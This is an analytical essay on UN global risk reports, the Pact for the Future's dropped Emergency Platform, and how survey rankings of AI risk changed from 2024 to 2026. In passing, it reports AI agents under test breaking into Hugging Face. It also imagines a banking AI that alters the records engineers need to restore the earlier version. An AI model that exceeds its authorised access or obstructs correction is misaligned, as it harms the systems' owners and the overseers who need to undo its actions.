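| Status quo | Unchanged | A convincing video campaign falsely shows a country preparing for war against an ally | Not by name; governments invest heavily in frontier technologies and data centres |
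| Progress | Improved | A new pandemic | International work on the pandemic improves AI, and unequal access to frontier technologies remains a concern |
| Breakthrough | Strong | A sudden worldwide failure of cybersecurity | Countries cooperate on AI, which is "safely integrated across sectors and regions" |

None of the four begins with an AI system failing, or with someone using one to cause mass harm. The false video in the status quo scenario is the nearest case, since such a campaign would now probably involve generative AI, but the story does not mention how anyone made it. Where AI appears by name, it is a useful tool. The danger is that only rich countries and large companies will have it. The wording on safe integration in the last scenario implies that AI could be unsafe, but the lab did not describe what governments did to make it safe. (The UN used AI to generate the illustrations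 for all four.)

The scenarios don't include nuclear war, even as a consequence. In the breakdown scenario, cooperation fails completely, the seas flood major cities, and famine drives people across borders. Wealthier countries protect their gains using "military" means, among others, and in reality several of those countries would have nuclear weapons. Survey respondents had named weapons of mass destruction among the most likely consequences of geopolitical tensions, and the lab was supposed to build on connections like this one.

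The selection procedure explains much of this. Each scenario features a risk from the list of Global Vulnerabilities, with one from each of the three groups and misinformation as the fourth. Weapons of mass destruction missed the list by 0.1, so they could not start a scenario. Only one risk could come from the technological group, and the lab chose cybersecurity. Respondents considered institutions less prepared for it than for AI and connected it more strongly with other risks. Both choices were defensible, but the method also included a stage for events "that could significantly alter the global risk landscape", and the lab could have introduced a failure of advanced AI or a nuclear strike there regardless of the survey scores.

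The lab also changed both the level of cooperation and the type of crisis between scenarios, which weakens them on every subject. The best-organised world faces a network failure that specialists fix within hours, while the worst-organised world faces the sea rising over its coasts. Readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from cooperation and how much from the crisis. Running one pandemic through all four worlds would have made the comparison cleaner, and the lab could then have done the same with an AI emergency.

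The versions in the body of the report leave out the modelling results, and the online version, the United Nations' *From Insights into Futures*, has the same short narratives. The stories may still help start a discussion among officials who have never thought about a worldwide cybersecurity failure. They would be less useful to someone planning for one, because the lab did not explain who took charge in those few hours, what authority they had, or what companies had agreed to do beforehand.

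### Can a survey of opinion measure rare disasters?

Most people have no experience of the worst events on the list, such as an asteroid strike, a nuclear war or an AI system out of control, and no feedback that would correct a mistaken view of them. It is therefore reasonable to doubt whether a survey of their opinions can rank these dangers against familiar ones like floods and false news stories.

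The UN's scales made the problem worse. A danger with a one per cent chance of killing half of humanity by 2050 has an expected toll of about 40 million lives. A careful respondent would have to call it extremely unlikely, and would give it perhaps 1 or 2 for likelihood and 7 for severity. Multiplied together, these give an importance score of at most 14, while the lowest score in the report is 23.4, for space-based events. A danger that was certain to make life moderately worse for the same number of people might get 7 for likelihood and 4 for severity, or 28, which would rank it as at least twice as important as the first.

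The bottom of the likelihood scale covers everything from one chance in fifty to one in a billion, and the top of the severity scale does not distinguish a terrible decade from human extinction. Averaging also hides minority views. If a tenth of respondents feared that AI could kill billions of people and rated its severity 7, while everyone else thought of bias and rated it 5, the average would be 5.2, and readers could not tell from it that anyone was worried about extinction.

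The UN answered this kind of objection in the report, acknowledging that technical risk assessments are important but arguing that perceptions "directly influence what actions can be taken at local, national and international levels". People's views affect which policies they will support and pay for. On this account, governments can use the survey to see where they could expect public backing, which they could not learn by calculating probabilities.

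The UN survey is worth running because, if officials and companies expect harm from AI within seven years, a government that wants an international agreement on it has a better chance than the 2023 policy briefs would have suggested. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *What three major risk reports tell us about the world's risk landscape* compares the survey with a poll of the general public in 147 countries about risks they have experienced, and with the World Economic Forum's survey of over 900 experts. It describes only the UN survey as focused on how well institutions are prepared.

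The defence is much weaker for how the UN then used the results. A survey that measures support for risks cannot also determine which risks deserve it. The UN seems to have been aware of this, because it wrote on the *UN Global Risk Report* website that space-based events and pandemics "remain overlooked". That description implies that these risks matter more than respondents thought, which the UN could have concluded only from some other source. Respondents mentioned the incorrect prioritisation of risks 871 times as a barrier to action, making it the fourth most common complaint.

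Low ratings could reinforce themselves. If people rate a risk low because they seldom hear about it, and officials pay less attention to it as a result, people will hear about it even less. Pandemics may be an example. In the 2026 survey, the perceived importance of pandemics and biorisks fell more than that of any other risk, which the United Nations attributed to a shift of attention since COVID-19.

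The UN could have published estimates based on past outbreaks alongside respondents' opinions about pandemics. AI has no such history, so opinion may be nearly all there is, and relying on a survey is less of a drawback. It then matters whose opinions the survey reports. The UN asked respondents about their fields of expertise, including information and communications technology, but did not report separately how respondents with that expertise rated AI. It also invited everyone to suggest important risks that were missing, but the report does not list the suggestions.

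### What the UN promised to do

Respondents saw joint action by governments as particularly effective against weapons of mass destruction, but the UN did not report which kind of action they preferred for AI. It analysed the barriers to action only for the ten most important risks, which did not include AI, pandemics or weapons of mass destruction.

Guterres made three commitments at the end of the report. He promised to create the team on false information immediately, and by early August 2025 the UN's communications department had begun to assess how such information affected the UN's own work, according to Dawn (2025). He also promised procedures for complex global shocks by December 2025 and a second edition of the report by December 2026. The second edition appeared in September 2026.

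AI received no commitment of its own, although it was one of the eleven Global Vulnerabilities and the risk most often expected to occur soon. Only misinformation got a dedicated team. The Independent Panel welcomed the report and looked forward to seeing the procedures, but still wanted either a council on global threats or an emergency platform that could act quickly in a crisis.

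## 2024–2026: What governments adopted in place of the Emergency Platform

In 2023, Guterres asked governments for an Emergency Platform, a standing authority to convene it, and a process that would start automatically once a shock was large enough. The Pact for the Future, which governments adopted in September 2024, contains none of these. The ambassadors of Germany and Namibia, who led the talks and wrote the drafts, left the automatic start out of the first version, and the rest was dropped over the following months. After this larger proposal failed, Guterres promised in the first Global Risk Report to produce operating procedures for complex global shocks by December 2025.

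### From "Emergency Platform" to "approaches"

Hoffman reprinted the passages on the Emergency Platform from the first four versions of the Pact. The fifth version is the fourth revision of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024). *The Pact for the Future* (United Nations, 2024) contains the adopted wording.

| Version (2024) | What governments would ask of the Secretary-General | Other changes |
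|---|---|---|
| **Zero draft, 26 January** | They "encourage" him to develop protocols and to "convene and operationalize an Emergency Platform" | Stresses sovereignty, territorial integrity and political independence |
| **Revision 1, 14 May** | They "request" him to "convene and operationalize emergency platforms in response to future complex global shocks" | Plural and lower case; each platform lasts for a finite period |
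| **Revision 2, 17 July** | "Develop, in consultation with Member States, protocols" for platforms | The request to convene is gone; adds "national ownership and consent" |
| **Revision 3, 27 August** | "Present for the consideration of Member States protocols" for platforms | He is to "promote the coordination" of the international system, no longer to coordinate it |
| **Revision 4, 13 September** | "Consider approaches to strengthen" the UN's response, "within existing authorities" | No platforms and no protocols |
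| **Adopted text, 22 September** | As in revision 4 | None |

The proposal was strongest in May. A request is firmer than encouragement, and a request to convene platforms for "future" shocks would have worked much like a standing authority, although none of these passages uses that phrase. Under revision 2, two months later, Guterres would still write criteria for starting and ending a platform, but the text did not say he could then use them.

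In August, Guterres was to "present" the protocols for governments to consider. Hoffman thought this implied that UN staff had already written them. But Guterres had said in 2023 that his staff would write them only after the Assembly had granted the authority, so governments probably wanted a chance to reject them.

Hoffman was confident at this stage that governments would agree on some kind of coordinating mechanism. He thought revision 3 would appeal to all sides. Governments that wanted little change would face no new agency or costs, those worried about sovereignty could count on being consulted, and UN agencies had a promise that the platforms would not interfere with their work. Seventeen days later, the text no longer included the platforms, the protocols, the criteria or the time limit.

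The paragraph on shocks then stayed the same until adoption, apparently because too little was left in it for governments to contest. Other parts of the Pact still changed. Revision 4 had 58 actions, and the adopted text has 56. Switzerland later told the Assembly that it regretted the loss of passages on climate and security and on intellectual property, according to the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024).

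### Who objected, and why

The drafts do not show which government asked for the platforms to be removed. Hoffman, writing before the removal, named the Group of 77 and China as the strongest critics, though he thought none of them had dismissed the idea entirely. The most vocal supporters were in western and northern Europe.

Critics complained mainly about sovereignty, overlap with existing bodies and a definition of "global" that favoured rich countries. Several changes to the drafts addressed these complaints. In July the drafters added "national ownership and consent", and in August they added protection for the UN's existing coordination of humanitarian relief.

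Some governments in the Global South also distrusted words such as "multistakeholder", which they thought favoured companies and organisations with ties to rich countries. Revisions 1 to 3 described the response to a shock as "multistakeholder", but revision 4 did not. This is a small sign that these governments prevailed in the last round, but donors that fund the existing relief system could also have disliked a rival to it.

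Statements made after the adoption do not settle the matter. On 7 October 2024 Pakistan spoke for a group of sixteen "like-minded" countries that included China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Cuba. It said that they had broken silence on some provisions, which it did not list, and that the Pact should have mentioned sovereign equality and non-interference in internal affairs. It also criticised the wording of five paragraphs, on subjects such as trade and climate finance, but not the paragraph on shocks. These countries would have had no reason to complain about that paragraph if they had got the platforms removed, or if they had never cared about it.

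Russia went further and tried to change the Pact on the day of its adoption. According to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), its amendment was based on the principle of non-interference and stressed the need to avoid duplicating effort. Critics of the platform had raised both concerns. Belarus and Nicaragua joined Russia in introducing the amendment, and *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) also lists Iran, Syria, Venezuela and North Korea as co-sponsors. Congo, speaking for the African states, proposed that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, including China, Pakistan and Cuba.

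The amendment came too late to explain what had happened to the platforms, but it shows that some governments still thought even the weakened Pact left the UN too much room to intervene. Russia's representative also called the Pact "simply a declaration, and a very vague one at that". Two weeks later Switzerland, which supported the Pact, made a similar point in milder terms, telling the Assembly that the text contained no reforms that governments had already decided on.

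### What Action 54 names

Armed conflict is the only kind of event named in Action 54, and governments included it to restrict when it would count as a complex global shock. A conflict "does not by itself constitute a complex global shock", although its effects on several sectors might. Action 54 does not mention AI, pandemics, climate change, nuclear weapons or any of the seven kinds of shock that Guterres had listed in 2023. A nuclear war would presumably fall under the clause on armed conflict, so someone would have to point out that its effects went beyond the fighting before it could be treated as a complex global shock.

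The surrounding text is not much more specific. In revision 4, the action two places before the one on shocks covers finance for climate change, and the action before the climate one covers economic crises. The text after Action 54 covers partnerships, where governments promised to strengthen companies' accountability for carrying out UN frameworks, and then outer space.

The Pact covers nuclear disarmament separately, in Action 25, and lethal autonomous weapons in Action 27. In the October debate, Austria complained that Action 25 did not reflect how urgent most states considered disarmament. Egypt regretted that governments had weakened the nuclear language in the Pact and deleted it from the Declaration on Future Generations.

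The main provisions on AI are in the Global Digital Compact, which applies only to the "non-military domain". In its third paragraph, governments recognised that new technologies bring "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", which is closer to researchers' fears about advanced AI than anything in Action 54. Mwangi and colleagues reported that Guterres told the summit governments had made the first "truly universal agreement" on the governance and risks of AI. But Action 54 does not refer to the Compact, and the Compact includes a principle of responding to "new and emerging risks" but no emergency procedure.

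Governments also narrowed the definition of a shock. In the 2023 brief and in revision 1, an event had to have severe consequences for a significant proportion of the world's population. From revision 2 onwards, those consequences also had to reach a significant proportion of countries. A disaster confined to India and China would harm more than a third of the world's people but only two of the UN's 193 members. Under the adopted wording, it would not clearly count as a shock until its effects had spread to other countries.

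The Assembly does not seem to have expected the work to need extra money. Just before the Assembly adopted the Pact, a UN official read out the paragraphs that would or might need additional funding. Paragraph 82, which contains Action 54, was not among them.

### The promised operating procedures

Although governments had refused the platform, the Secretary-General could still prepare his own staff. The UN's progress page for this part of the Pact, *Action 54(a)*, listed two steps as completed. The first was an internal task team, due by the end of April 2025. The second, due two months later, was a short paper that mapped existing mechanisms, defined the main concepts and planned how to involve governments. Guterres's executive office was then to consult governments in the last quarter of 2025.

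The first Global Risk Report came out days after the second deadline, and its promise of procedures by December fits the same timetable. But if consultations ran from October to December, staff would have had at most a few weeks to turn governments' comments into finished procedures.

On 3 January 2026 the UN's progress page had no entry for the operating procedures and did not mention AI, and web searches for the procedures found neither a text nor an announcement. The UN may still have met its deadline without publishing them, since operating procedures for staff are often internal documents. But people outside the organisation cannot check whether the procedures list kinds of shock or whether AI is one of them. This matters particularly for companies, which would have to know whom to call.

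Governments reviewed progress on the Pact at least twice in 2026. Germany and Namibia held a briefing with Guterres's executive office on 27 February, according to IISD (2026). At an informal meeting of the General Assembly on 14 July, speakers repeatedly said that people should judge the Pact by improvements in their lives, not by the ambition of its text (IISD, 2026). Governments plan a formal review in 2028, after Guterres has left office, which would be the obvious occasion to reopen the question of a platform.

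### Three cases under the 2023 factors

The 2023 United Nations brief therefore still contains the only published test for a complex global shock, and the test's four factors have no thresholds. COVID-19 is the clearest example of such a shock.

A second case is real but much smaller. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026.

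In the third case, which is hypothetical, banks in forty countries use the same AI system to approve payments, and after an update it starts rejecting most of them. Together, the countries have 1.6 billion people and produce $30 trillion a year. Engineers need ten days to restore service because the system has also altered the records they would use to return to the earlier version. During those days the countries lose a tenth of their normal output, and 5,000 people die because hospitals and pharmacies cannot pay for supplies.

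| | COVID-19 | Attack on Hugging Face | Payment failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | Passes: 15 million deaths in two years | Fails: the damage did not disrupt life for large numbers of people | Doubtful: few deaths by comparison, but over a billion people cannot pay for things normally |
| **Reach** | Passes: worldwide | Fails: the target was one company | Probably passes: about a fifth of countries and a fifth of the world's people |
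| **Complexity** | Passes: health, trade, schools, finance | Fails: mainly a task for security specialists | Passes: banks, a software developer, hospitals, food suppliers |
| **Existing mechanisms** | Passes: WHO could not manage the economic effects | Unclear: no UN body is responsible, but none is needed | Passes in part: no UN body could repair the system, so a platform would have none to support |
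| **Whom the Secretary-General would consult** | President of the Assembly, national authorities, WHO, international lenders; perhaps the President of the Security Council | Nobody, since he would not consider a platform | President of the Assembly, forty governments or their regional organisations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF); the President of the Security Council if anyone suspected an attack |
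| **Who would supply experts** | WHO, with economists from the lenders | The companies and outside investigators | The IMF, the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) and, above all, the developer |

COVID-19 easily meets the criteria in hindsight. At the end of January 2020, when international coordination could have done the most good, there were a few hundred known deaths, nearly all in China. Based on the evidence available that week, COVID-19 would have failed the criteria for severity and reach unless the Secretary-General had relied on forecasts. The brief does not rule out using forecasts, but it does not specify how certain they would have to be.

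The Hugging Face attack shows the same weakness in a smaller incident. It was far too small to justify convening an Emergency Platform. But if AI systems do become capable of causing a worldwide emergency, incidents like this are likely to be the best warning. A test that weighs the damage from one event cannot take account of them, so someone else has to notice the pattern.

The payment failure is the hardest to judge. The forty countries produce about $820 billion in ten days and would lose about a tenth of that, $82 billion. The loss is less than 0.1 per cent of a year's world output, compared with the 3.5 per cent by which the world economy shrank in 2020. The death toll would be one three-thousandth of the UN's figure for COVID-19. The Secretary-General might well decide against a platform on these numbers, but he might decide in favour based on how many people could not buy food in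 the usual way. The brief allows for both measures.

If consulting forty governments took four days and assembling the participants took another three, the first meeting would be on the eighth day of a ten-day crisis. The IMF could lend to governments that ran short of foreign currency, but a loan would not restore card payments. Probably only the developer's engineers would understand the fault, and the brief included no way to require the company to send them.

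The risk-agnostic design would let the Secretary-General convene people in the first days of a crisis, even if nobody yet knew whether an AI system, a cyberattack or a damaged cable had caused it. But he would need an explanation soon afterwards, to decide whom to ask for help and whether other countries should switch the same system off.

Because governments did not adopt the platform, it makes no formal difference whether a crisis passes the test. The Secretary-General could still bring people together in any of the three cases, as he did over food prices in 2022, though anyone he invited could refuse. But the roster of specialists and the agreements with their employers would need to be in place before the crisis, and Action 54 provides for neither.

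Action 54's principle of "national ownership and consent" may also create a new difficulty. In disaster relief, the relevant consent is usually that of the country where the victims are. In the payment failure, the forty governments would presumably welcome help, but the government of the developer's home country might not want foreign officials examining the system. The Pact does not specify whose consent would count.

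### Preparing the UN for an AI emergency

None of the 2025 proposals amounts to a UN plan for AI emergencies. The Independent Panel wanted its platform or council mainly because of pandemics, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* is addressed to developers, and the foresight network that Yusuf and colleagues proposed might spot a danger earlier but would not organise the response.

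Any fuller plan would face objections that governments had already raised about AI at the UN. In the October 2024 debate, the United States said that nothing in the Global Digital Compact required a new UN office on AI and that it "does not support such a concept". It also warned against duplicating existing work, as did the European Union. Switzerland wanted new initiatives to build on existing bodies, and the United Kingdom wanted the UN to complement wider international efforts. But China said the UN should lead, because a "small circle" of countries should not monopolise the governance of new technologies.

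These governments were talking about ordinary governance, but a permanent UN team for AI emergencies would face the same complaint. The complaint is weaker for emergencies than for principles and standards, because many organisations discuss how companies should develop AI, but it is much harder to name one whose job is to bring governments and developers together after a system fails in forty countries.

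A more serious objection is that the UN might be the wrong place. It acts slowly and has no authority over the companies, and the few governments whose companies build the most capable systems could talk to one another directly. That would be quicker and more useful in some emergencies, but it would leave out most of the countries affected. In the payment failure, nearly all the forty governments would be customers of a foreign developer, with no AI industry of their own and no part in those talks.

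Much of the preparation would not require a new office or another vote. The Secretary-General's staff could include an AI failure among the scenarios for their procedures, agree on contacts at the main developers, and rehearse a case like the payment failure once a year. This would fall within the "existing authorities" that governments told him to use, although they could fairly ask what other work the staff would have to drop. When Russia's representative introduced his amendment, he had reminded the Assembly that the UN was in a budget crisis.

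## 2026: The second UN Global Risk Report

Governments rejected the Emergency Platform, but the UN went ahead with another of Guterres's 2021 proposals, the Global Risk Report. The second edition came out on 15 September 2026, less than five months after its survey closed on 24 April, so its survey responses were much more recent at publication than the first edition's.

About 1,300 people in 155 countries took part in the survey, according to the United Nations, up from 1,111 in 136 countries in 2024. The average was just over eight people per country in both years. The questions described in *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), an article from China's state news agency, Xinhua, closely match those of 2024.

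The second report keeps the same 28 risks in the same five groups. Before the first survey, the United Nations had tested this selection in "red team" exercises to look for faults. Keeping the list makes the two editions easier to compare, but any concern about AI that has arisen since 2024 has to fit under an existing entry.

That entry still combines AI with frontier technologies, and nothing in the UN's summary of the 2026 results suggests that the definition changed. If it didn't, a higher score could again reflect anything from biased software to systems that nobody can control. If the UN did change it, for instance by adding loss of control, the new wording could explain some of the rise.

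### What moved 16 places

Large-scale war rose more than any other risk, and several news outlets misreported the change. allAfrica wrote that war had climbed 16 places "up the rankings", and its headline said the world feared war more than any other global risk. The Salvadoran newspaper Diario Co Latino, in its version of an agency story, *Alertan sobre riesgo de una guerra a gran escala* (2026), described the 16 places as a rise in probability.

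War rose 16 places in imminence, the ranking of how soon respondents expected each risk to do harm, as Xinhua and Hürriyet Daily News correctly reported. The South Korean daily Segye Ilbo's *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026) reports that war rose from 21st to 5th in imminence and from 10th to 4th in importance, the score that combines likelihood and severity. Inaction on climate change is still first in importance, ahead of misinformation and geopolitical tension, according to the Indian newspaper Sakal's *तिसऱ्या महायुद्धाची भीती वाढतेय; युद्धापेक्षाही जगासमोर कोणते मोठे संकट?* (2026).

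Xinhua's other figures confirm that the big changes it lists cannot be changes in importance ranking. It reports that biodiversity decline fell 17 places, but Sakal lists that risk as tenth in importance. A risk that fell 17 places could rank no higher than 18th.

| Risk | Importance, 2024 | Importance, 2026 | Regional rankings, 2024 | Regional rankings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate inaction | 1st | 1st | Top ten in all seven regions | High in all seven |
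| Large-scale war | 10th | 4th | Top five in one region | Top ten in all seven, top five in six |
| AI and frontier technologies | 17th | 12th | Top ten in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and in Northern Africa and Western Asia | Newly in the top ten in Europe and Northern America |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 16th | Outside the top ten | Top ten in one region | Newly in the top ten in Central and Southern Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania |
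| New pandemic | 12th | 20th | Top ten in two regions | Top ten in none |
| Biorisks | 11th | 19th | With pandemics, a leading concern in three regions | Top ten in none |

The most quoted figures also concern timing. Thirty-six per cent of respondents expected large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76 per cent within seven years. These people may not all have been predicting a war. If the UN again asked respondents to choose a starting period for every risk, someone who thought war was unlikely but would come soon if it came at all could have given the same answer as someone who was sure of it.

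### AI's rise to twelfth

The UN wrote that concerns about AI and frontier technologies "rose sharply". Segye Ilbo reported that AI ranked twelfth in importance, up five places from 2024. Sakal reported that it ranked eleventh, but twelfth is probably right, because AI ranked seventeenth in 2024 and the changes in rank that Segye Ilbo reported for war, pandemics and biorisks also match the 2024 table.

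Five places is a small difference in points. In 2024, only 1.1 points separated AI from the risk in twelfth place, on a scale that goes up to 49. Many risks in the middle of that table had nearly the same score, so a small change of opinion could move one a long way. "Sharply" fairly describes the change in rank, but the underlying ratings may have changed only slightly.

AI entered the top ten in Europe and Northern America, where it had not been in 2024. That region supplied 46 per cent of respondents to the first survey. If its share was similar in 2026, a rise of one point there would have raised the world average by nearly half a point, so opinion in that region could account for much of AI's higher rank. According to allAfrica, worry about AI, a global financial crisis and the power of technology companies grew in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, where AI was already in the top ten.

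The last of these has its own entry, "Technology-Driven Power Concentration", which the UN included in the sharp rise. The two entries overlap, since a few companies build the most capable AI systems. Sakal's explanation of AI risk was almost entirely about this kind of concentration. Advanced AI needs a lot of money, computing power, data and skilled staff, so the gap could widen between countries that develop it and countries that only use it. For India, the newspaper's concerns were rules for AI, the protection of personal data, jobs and access to the technology's benefits. It did not mention a system escaping human control or helping someone to kill large numbers of people. One newspaper's reading is weak evidence of what 1,300 respondents had in mind, but it is a natural reading of the entry.

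The change in the ranking of biorisks is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Researchers on catastrophic risk often worry that AI could help someone design a pathogen. If many respondents had been thinking of this, concern about AI and concern about biorisks would probably have risen together. Instead, AI rose five places and biorisks fell eight, though other things, such as fading memories of COVID-19, could explain the fall.

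Respondents to the first survey already expected harm from AI soon. In Xinhua's list of the biggest changes in imminence since then, war comes first, followed by a global financial crisis and a collapse of supply chains, each up 12 places, and cybersecurity breakdown, up seven. AI is not on the list, though it may have moved by a few places. The main change for AI in the second edition is that people rated it as more important.

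Respondents also drew 705 connections between the risks, according to allAfrica. Twenty-eight risks form only 378 pairs, so the UN must have counted each direction separately, with a link from war to financial crisis distinct from a link from financial crisis to war. That makes 756 possible links, of which respondents made 93 per cent. This high share is unsurprising, because among more than a thousand respondents somebody will connect almost any two risks.

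The strongest link was between geopolitical tension and war. Respondents thought shortages of natural resources, economic fragmentation, misinformation and weak international institutions all made geopolitical tension worse. AI was not one of these four factors, although governments compete over it, and it was not among Hürriyet Daily News's examples of the most interconnected risks. AI may still contribute through misinformation, which is listed as a separate risk.

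### Preparedness

Respondents rated institutions as worst prepared for technological risks, and all four of these risks are near the bottom of the ranking. Xinhua reported that technology-driven power concentration ranked 22nd of 28, AI 24th, cybersecurity breakdown 26th and geo-engineering disasters (accidents from deliberate attempts to alter the climate) 27th.

AI has dropped three places from 21st in 2024, which is too small a change to show that institutions became less prepared. If the UN again gave each respondent five risks at random to rate for preparedness, AI received about 230 sets of ratings. With that many, an average can easily be off by 0.1, the same difference that separated AI from both pandemics and weapons of mass destruction in 2024. The low position of the whole group is a firmer result, and it is not new. Dawn reported that the first edition placed cybersecurity among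 the five risks for which institutions were least prepared.

War changed much more. According to allAfrica, it was the only risk in the top six on all four of the survey's measures: importance, imminence, connections with other risks, and lack of preparedness. That puts it 23rd or lower for preparedness, and since Xinhua's figures show other risks at 24th, 26th and 27th, war must be 23rd, 25th or 28th. In 2024 it scored 4.3, the average for all risks, and the UN left it off the list of Global Vulnerabilities. Any sensible rule based on importance and preparedness would now include it. Guterres wrote in the foreword that "the institutions expected to respond are seen as less able to act", and the rankings for war support this.

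Hürriyet Daily News reported that respondents thought institutions were better at detecting risks and warning of them than at reducing them. AI was a partial exception in 2024. Institutions scored almost as low for identifying AI risks as for reducing them, but much higher for identifying the danger of climate inaction than for reducing it. To do better on AI, governments would therefore have had to start with detection, whereas they already know most of what they need to know about climate.

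According to Diario Co Latino, respondents named a lack of shared data and information as one of the main obstacles. They were answering about global risks in general, but the problem is especially relevant to AI because the companies that build the most capable systems hold most of the evidence about them. 86 per cent of respondents called funding for preventing and reducing risks inadequate. This is weaker evidence of a shortfall than it seems, because many of them work on risk professionally and could expect to benefit from more funding.

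### Pandemics, climate change and weapons

Pandemics and biorisks each fell eight places in importance, more than any other risk, and left the top ten in every region. New pathogens did not become comparably less likely or less deadly over those two years. The UN's explanation that attention has shifted since COVID-19 is reasonable but awkward, because the pandemic prompted this UN effort.

Climate inaction remained first in importance, but the United Nations noted that environmental risks as a group slipped slightly. Pollution fell from second to sixth. The falls in imminence were much steeper, with biodiversity decline dropping 17 places, pollution 10 and natural resource shortages eight.

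These falls are hard to take at face value. Biodiversity loss dropped 17 places in a list of 28 risks, so it must now rank 18th or lower. That means respondents as a group expected at least 17 other risks to do serious harm sooner, even though species are already being lost. Biodiversity did not recover between 2024 and 2026, so either respondents' attention moved to war and the economy, or the UN changed how it turned answers about timing into a ranking. In both cases the imminence ranking is a poor guide to when harm will come.

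Weapons of mass destruction entered the top ten in three regions, including Central and Southern Asia, where India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons. Worldwide, they stayed outside the top ten while war rose to fourth. These rankings can be consistent, even though a large war between nuclear-armed states is the most obvious way such weapons might be used. A respondent could think a large war fairly likely and the use of nuclear weapons much less so, and low likelihood greatly reduces a risk's importance score even when its severity is extreme.

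### Can two surveys show a trend?

Each edition is a separate survey, so differences between them may come from changes in who answered as well as changes in opinion. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the UN's sample again drew on government, business, civil society, academia and international organisations, but the mix of groups or regions could have shifted.

A change in the regional mix of respondents could explain a rise of one or two places in AI's ranking, but probably not five. As a rough calculation, suppose that respondents in Europe and Northern America scored AI two points lower than everyone else in 2024, and that their share of the sample then fell from 46 to 36 per cent. AI's average would rise by 0.2 points even if opinions within each region stayed the same. In the 2024 ranking, that would have moved AI up one place, past weapons of mass destruction, but not up to twelfth.

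Chance is harder to rule out. If people's ratings of likelihood and severity typically varied by 1.5 points around an average of 5.6, and the two ratings were unrelated, individual importance scores would typically vary by about 12 points. Chance alone could then make two averages based on 1,111 and 1,300 people differ by nearly one point. In 2024, AI's score was 1.1 points from twelfth place. If people who thought a risk likely also tended to think it severe, chance could produce a larger difference. However, a respondent who gives every risk a high score affects all 28 averages but has little effect on their order, so ranks are somewhat steadier than scores.

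War's rise is much better supported than AI's. War rose on several measures and is in the top ten in all seven regions, so a change in the regional mix could not have produced its rise. The same is true of the fall of pandemics, which happened in every region. The evidence for AI's rise is that it moved up five places in importance and entered the top ten in Europe and Northern America, the region with the largest sample in 2024. A real increase in concern about AI is therefore more likely than not, though it was probably small.

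The passing of time also affects the answers on timing. A person who in 2024 expected a large war in 2032 would have had to choose a period more than seven years away. In 2026 the same person, with the same opinion, would be among the 76 per cent who expected one within seven years. This applies to any risk that people place in the future, so it raises the percentages who expect a risk soon from one edition to the next, even if nobody has become more worried.

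Recent events also affect how people rate risks. Sakal put the results in the context of Russia's war in Ukraine and the conflict in West Asia, which would have been in the news during the survey. The survey closed before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and before the incidents that followed that summer, so these could not have influenced the ratings. AI might have ranked higher if the UN had asked in September, though the effect might have been temporary. Pandemics were in the top ten in two regions in 2024 and in none in 2026, without any sign that the danger had shrunk, and concern about AI could fade in the same way after a year or two without major incidents.

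### Comparison with the World Economic Forum

The United Nations called its 2024 questionnaire the "Global Risks Perception Survey", the same name as the World Economic Forum's survey. The latest edition of each had about 1,300 respondents, so the two are easy to confuse. The Forum published its results on 14 January 2026, before the UN began its latest survey.

The World Economic Forum asks about three periods: the current year, the two years to 2028 and the ten years to 2036. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten. The UN gives each risk a single importance score, based on likelihood up to 2050, and AI ranked twelfth. The two organisations' rankings aren't directly comparable, because the questions differ and the UN's entry also includes frontier technologies.

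The two organisations' surveys roughly agree on timing, since serious harm from AI beginning around 2030 would fit both the Forum's rankings and the UN's answers from 2024. But the surveys are not independent, because the respondents to both are largely professionals who read the same news and, in some cases, the same reports.

The two surveys' figures on war also measure different things. In the World Economic Forum survey, 14 per cent of respondents selected armed conflict between states as the leading risk for 2026, behind "geoeconomic confrontation", in which countries use trade, finance and technology as weapons against one another, at 18 per cent. In the UN survey, 36 per cent expected large-scale war within a year. The Forum's respondents had to choose one risk from the whole list, while the UN's gave a date for each risk, so many more than 14 per cent of the Forum's respondents may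 have expected a war.

The World Economic Forum was more specific than the UN about remedies. Its respondents chose from nine approaches to the risks they had rated 6 or 7 for severity over ten years, including insurance and other financial instruments, national rules, agreements among a few countries, global treaties and development assistance. The UN reported that its respondents still thought joint action by governments was the most effective response. This leaves open whether they wanted a treaty among all states or an arrangement among the few that matter most. Governments disagreed about the same question when they discussed AI in October 2024.

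The UN has only the 2024 and 2026 surveys to compare, so readers cannot tell whether either one was unusual. The World Economic Forum has published 21 editions of its Global Risks Report, which lets readers check whether a jump in one year lasted.

### After Guterres

Guterres ended the first edition with specific commitments, but the statement the United Nations quotes from the second on its web page is an appeal to "act while cooperation can still shape a safer course". The list of key findings contains no recommendation about AI to governments or companies. The survey's respondents came closer to proposing a plan. They blamed weak governance and coordination, a lack of political consensus, declining trust and accountability, and poor prioritisation, and they wanted governments to act together. But a survey of 28 risks cannot establish which governments should meet about AI or what they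 should agree.

The report depends heavily on the Secretary-General's office, which wrote the first edition, and Guterres leaves his post on 31 December 2026. He started the series on his own initiative, so his successor could stop it without asking the General Assembly, or let it lapse by giving the staff other work. The successor will also inherit an organisation that is cutting posts and spending, where a survey of opinion is easy to give up.

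There are some reasons to think the report will continue. Five governments paid for the first edition, so it did not depend wholly on the UN's regular budget, and universities in Singapore and Denver did much of the technical work. The Lloyd's Register Foundation Institute, which supported the UN's 2024 survey, works on public understanding of risk whether or not the UN publishes a report. With a questionnaire and a method already in place, a third edition should be cheaper than the first. But the researchers would need the UN's name and contacts to get answers from governments.

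The Futures Lab could take over the report, since it already supplied the scenarios and has staff outside New York. But it has to raise its own funding, and its main work is training and advising UN staff. Because it depends on voluntary contributions, it would also have to consider what its donors want to read. The Secretary-General's office would risk less by publishing an unwelcome ranking.

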